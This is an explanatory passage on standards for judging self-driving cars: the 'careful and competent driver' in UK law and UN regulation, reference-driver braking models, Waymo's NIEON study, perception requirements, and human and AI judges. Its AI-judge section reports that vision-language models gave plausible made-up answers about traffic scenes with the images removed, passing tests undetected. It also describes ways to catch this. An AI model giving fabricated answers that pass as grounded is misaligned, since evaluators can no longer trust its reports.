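If both versions lack the same rule, they will behave alike, so comparing them won't reveal the problem. For example, if neither the old nor the new version of Waymo's software had a rule for how long a police officer's signal lasts, comparing the two would have shown no difference.

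## Can a careful human driver serve as the standard?

Most people who had stopped for a police officer would stay put if a lorry briefly hid the officer, although no driving instructor teaches a rule for that case. Regulators and testers can therefore try requiring the car to drive at least as well as a good driver, instead of writing down all the rules. Engineers call the chosen driver, or a computer model of one, a reference driver. Someone still has to choose the driver and find out what that driver would do.

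### "Careful and competent" in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026) and invited comments until 9 September, according to its press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

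People disagreed about which driver to choose. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had put forward three options:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

The verdict on a self-driving car can depend on whether it is judged by who is to blame for a crash, by what a careful driver would have done, or by the average human driver's record. If another driver cuts in and the car fails to brake although it had time, the other driver may be to blame, but a careful driver would have avoided the crash. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than someone sober and attentive.

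The draft adopts the careful and competent driver as its standard, which the government stresses is higher than the average driver. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, and many asked what it meant. A call for evidence in 2025 produced no clear definition either. Members of the public at workshops often found the phrase ambiguous. They described careful driving by what a driver does, such as anticipating hazards, rather than by crash statistics.

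The government therefore turned the standard into ten principles, most of which describe behaviour. One requires a vehicle to take "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" when it detects a hazard. Another requires it to interact safely with vulnerable road users, which includes being considerate around them. Neither specifies how much room to give a wobbling cyclist. Using a careful driver as the standard was supposed to replace a list of required behaviours, but the draft defines that driver with such a list, and much of its wording has open texture.

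The government also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It rejected this partly because British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results for some time. Crash figures are also available only after a vehicle is on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise it.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver for automated lane-keeping systems. The driver would be as proficient as someone who qualifies to train as a driving examiner. Such people exist, so testers could watch how they drive. However, they would not all drive alike, and testers could not safely put them through hundreds of near-collisions.

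The new UN regulation on automated driving systems also requires a level of safety at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver", but only "as a general concept". The regulation remains a draft until at least the end of January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries concerned six months to object. It becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had reported in June 2026 that it would take effect in about a month.

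Guidance on the regulation leaves the choice of driver largely to manufacturers. They should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and they may use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The guidance does not treat any one approach as better, so two companies could measure their cars against different drivers and both comply. GlobalAutoRegs records that Britain proposed similar wording on 31 May 2026. In September, Britain also listed requirements in the regulation that have no matching provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

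### One cut-in, three drivers

The introduction to UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to manage all situations without endangering anyone, according to a copy published by MarkLines. The regulation also includes a driver model that a computer can simulate, which testers use to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones.

In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the model driver releases the accelerator, which slows the car at 0.4 m/s², and then brakes at up to 7.59 m/s². Braking increases at 12.65 m/s³, so it reaches full strength in 0.6 seconds. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the regulation's reaction time as 0.75 seconds.

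Suppose a car cuts in and continues at a steady speed, 10 m/s slower than the model driver.

| What the model driver does | Duration | How much the gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Builds up braking | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |

To avoid a collision, the model driver needs a gap of about 17 metres when the danger becomes apparent. (The table leaves out the effect of lifting the foot off the accelerator, which would reduce this by less than a metre.) If an automated vehicle hits the other car after a cut-in at 20 metres, it has failed, because the model driver would have stopped in time. If the gap was 14 metres, the tester would excuse the collision, because the model driver would also have crashed, at a closing speed of nearly 7 m/s.

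Another part of the same regulation implies a simpler driver, who reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² straight away. This driver needs 3.5 metres to react and 8.3 metres to brake, 11.8 metres in total, and so would have avoided the collision at 14 metres. The comparison assumes that both drivers notice the danger at the same moment. A driver who notices it half a second earlier, as the other car drifts towards the lane line, gains another 5 metres.

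*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses a driver whose reaction time varies, with a mean of 0.92 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.28 seconds, and whose braking is limited to 6 m/s². If such drivers braked at the limit as soon as they reacted, about 7% would avoid the collision at 14 metres and about 83% at 20 metres. A varying reaction time is more realistic than a fixed one, but somebody has to decide what percentage makes a collision preventable. That decision affects a common situation. The paper reports 297 cut-ins in 63 hours of driving, almost five an hour.

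### Do the models drive like careful people?

The simulated driver in the careful-driver model does nothing except release the accelerator until it recognises a danger, and then it brakes fully. Real drivers often slow down a little when they see trouble developing. The regulation's other driver model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, can brake gently while the risk is still small.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* compared the regulation's two models with real drivers. The researchers took 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large study that recorded people's everyday driving. In each, another car cut in and the driver avoided a collision. The researchers simulated what each model would have done in the driver's place. Both models behaved rather differently from the drivers. One generally braked later and crashed in three of the 38 cases.

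In those three cases, a tester using that model would excuse an automated vehicle for a collision that a real driver had avoided. These drivers weren't selected for being especially careful, so the result is worrying for a model of a careful driver. But near-crashes include only cases in which the driver avoided a collision, sometimes perhaps by luck. According to a European Commission presentation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, SHRP2 also contains 1,402 crashes, and the models might have avoided some of those. A fair comparison would include both crashes and near-crashes.

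Waymo built a reference driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This driver is never drunk or tired and never looks away. Its reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent in each situation. Waymo derived these reaction times from recordings of people responding to real traffic conflicts.

In 2022 Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then simulated the crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move first with NIEON and then with Waymo's software. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

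The choice between an attentive and an average driver matters a lot. NIEON, the attentive driver, would have prevented more than half of these collisions, so a car could do much better than the people in them and still fall short of NIEON. NIEON is a demanding standard because no real person is always attentive. The British consultation mentions one operator's comparison with an "ideal human driver", apparently Waymo's, and suggests that under some definitions this driver may resemble the careful and competent one.

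The comparison between NIEON and Waymo's software is less conclusive. The crashes were few and came from one city, so a few cases could change the difference between 62.5% and 75%. Waymo built both the reference driver and the car. The study started with crashes between human drivers, so it could not include dangers that only an automated vehicle would create, such as driving past a stopped school bus to get out of its way.

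### Driving that involves no emergency

These models describe how a driver responds to an emergency. They can help a tester decide whether a car should have avoided a collision, but not whether it waited too long behind a slow cyclist or should have let another driver merge.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026) reports 108 runs in which a car cut in front of a vehicle driven by the open-source system Autoware. Autoware passed because it never hit the other car. The testers also graded parts of its response with labels such as "assertive", "normal" and "conservative". For example, they count 8 to 16 seconds as a normal time to return to the original speed, and Autoware took 13.9 to 15.3 seconds.

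Autoware's average braking was between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s² in every run, even though 0.11 m/s² would have been enough in the easiest one. A human driver might barely ease off the accelerator there. Someone following the car might find braking at 2 m/s² odd, though it isn't dangerous in itself. A tester would not notice the excess braking by checking only whether Autoware could avoid a crash as well as the Regulation 157 driver.

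The grades also depend on when the measurement starts. In 98 of the 108 runs, Autoware's reaction time was zero because it began braking at the start of the measured period. This earned it the label "fast", but the zero probably reflects how the testers defined the start more than how quickly Autoware reacts.

A reference driver for ordinary traffic would need a model of courtesy as well as reaction times. When two cars meet on a narrow street, one careful driver may pull in where another would go first, because they read the oncoming car's movements differently. An engineer could model either driver, but a car that did the opposite would not necessarily be wrong.

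### Seeing at least as well as a person

The same idea can apply to perception software alone. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020), Hu, Salay and colleagues accept that a full specification of such software may be infeasible. They propose a partial one that a tester can check without defining "pedestrian": if a change to an image does not affect what people see in it, the change must not affect what the software detects.

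Researchers write the requirement in three steps. First, they use studies of human vision to find changes that people can ignore, such as slight noise or a small rotation. Next, they describe the change mathematically. Finally, a program gradually strengthens the change to find the range the software must handle. The program can use a formula to estimate whether people would notice the difference, instead of asking a person each time.

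Within that range, some of the software's results must stay the same and others must change to match the image. If a pedestrian moves 10 pixels to the left, the box the software draws around the pedestrian must move too, but the label must still be "pedestrian". These requirements are called metamorphic relations, and human perception sets their limits.

Hu and colleagues tried this on YOLO v4, a widely used object detector, by adding random noise to a street photograph. The formula put the limit for invisible noise at a variance of 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, YOLO misclassified a sign as a traffic light and detected a car that it had missed in the original photograph. The car was really there, so the second change was an improvement, but both count as failures because the requirement tests only for consistency.

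The limit of 0.067 also looks too high. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is common, this variance means each pixel typically changes by about 0.26. Most people would easily see that much noise. The failure at 0.001 still counts, since the typical change there is only about 0.03. But the example suggests that testers should check such a formula against real people before using it to set requirements.

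A requirement based on human vision is also lenient in some conditions. If people cannot see a pedestrian in thick fog, the software does not have to detect one to meet the requirement. A car with radar might still detect the pedestrian, and a regulator could reasonably expect it to. A careful driver would slow down because they couldn't see, so a tester would have to judge the car's speed as well as its perception.

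### Driving like the recordings

Testers can also compare a car with recordings of people, without building a model of a driver. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe the usual way to train a network to imitate drivers, which is to minimise its average error. The same average can serve as a score for likeness to human driving:

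score = (1/N) · Σ (a<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>)²

- N is the number of recorded moments.
- a<sub>i</sub> is what the person did at moment i, such as how far they steered to one side.
- p<sub>i</sub> is what the software would have done at that moment.

A lower score means closer imitation, but not necessarily better driving. Suppose a fallen branch lies in the middle of a wide, empty one-way street. Half the recorded drivers pass 2 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 2 metres to the right.

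| Software's path | Squared error against drivers who went left | Squared error against drivers who went right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres to the left | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Straight into the branch | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The path into the branch gets the best possible score, although no driver took it. A tester could instead compare the software with whichever recorded driver it most resembles. Passing on either side would then score 0. This method requires many recordings of the same situation, which testers rarely have when the situation is dangerous.

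The score also penalises harmless differences in timing. A car that starts going round the branch half a second later than the person will score worse in an open-loop test, where the software plans a path once and gets no feedback. It may still pass the branch safely in a closed-loop test, where the software gets a new view at every step.

Testers can also allow for variety by comparing the car's overall patterns with those of human drivers, such as how often each leaves a gap of a given size. But a car that matches human patterns copies people's faults, including the close merges that Esterle and colleagues found, along with their skills.

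Similarity to human drivers is a better standard for the simulated traffic around a self-driving car than for the car itself. Rahmani and colleagues report that the simple rule-based models that many simulators use for other vehicles poorly reproduce the variety of real drivers. Some simulated drivers should follow too closely or hesitate, because a self-driving car will meet people who do, but the car itself should not imitate them.

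### Ratings by people

People can judge a drive without comparing it with a particular recording, so they can approve of a car passing a fallen branch on either side. Companies already pay raters to score difficult scenes, and researchers have asked experienced drivers which of two drives is more reasonable. But raters disagree, and a small panel can give an answer that most people would reject.

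Suppose 70% of drivers would accept a certain overtaking manoeuvre. If a tester asks three drivers chosen at random, a majority will reject it about 22% of the time. With 15 drivers, this falls to about 5%. A larger panel gives a better estimate of what drivers think, but the tester still has to decide whose opinion should count.

The video may also leave out information the rater needs. A rater who can't see behind the car can't tell whether it forced someone to brake. Raters who know that a drive ended in a crash may also judge an earlier decision more harshly than they otherwise would, so a tester might stop the video just before the outcome and ask whether the decision looked reasonable.

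### Verdicts by AI

When there are too many drives for people to watch, an AI model can evaluate them, as Waymo's Critic does. Researchers have also tried language models and vision-language models, which can interpret images as well as text. Such a model could identify inconsiderate driving without a formula for consideration. But it may be wrong, and testers need a way to measure how often it makes mistakes.

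Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, show one way an AI judge can appear better than it is. They asked 12 vision-language models questions about images of traffic scenes, such as where a vehicle was heading or what the car should do next, then degraded or removed the images. The models often gave plausible answers with no image, and scored about as well as they had with clear ones. Another AI model grading the answers could miss that they were made up.

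This was partly because the questions were too predictable. In the dataset on which Xie and colleagues built their test, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's next movement. A model that always gave this answer would look fairly competent without examining anything. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers in their own version to make this harder. They also found that the models rarely mentioned damage to an image unless asked.

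Xie and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the error rates may not apply to current judges. Testers can still use the method on any judge by removing the video of a drive. If the model gives the same verdict without it, the model did not base that verdict on what the car did. The questions were also about understanding a scene, so even a perfect score would not show that a model's verdicts on acceptable driving match people's.

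Liang and colleagues compared automated verdicts with the opinions of licensed drivers, and the two matched in about two thirds of cases. Before using a metamorphic relation, their system had GPT-4o check it with three yes-or-no questions: whether the relation's parts appeared in the traffic rule, whether the relation supported the rule, and whether the parts were consistent with each other. None of the questions covered whether a good driver would behave that way in the given scene. That helps explain why the relation about keeping speed at a green light, which is wrong for a stationary car, passed the check.

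Before relying on an AI judge, a tester could have people review a sample of drives without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then compare the two sets of verdicts. Because faults are rare, a high rate of agreement doesn't show that the drives the judge flags are really faulty. Suppose one drive in 1,000 contains a fault, and the judge flags 90% of faulty drives and 1% of good ones. Its verdicts then match a perfect reviewer's about 99% of the time. But in a million drives it flags 900 faulty ones and 9,990 good ones, so only about 8% of the drives it flags contain a fault.

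The judge will also miss 100 faults among the about 989,000 drives it passes. People would have to review nearly 10,000 of those drives, on average, to find one fault. A tester can make the search easier by giving the judge drives with known faults, such as a car passing a stopped school bus, and counting how many it misses. But this tests the judge only on faults that somebody has already thought of.
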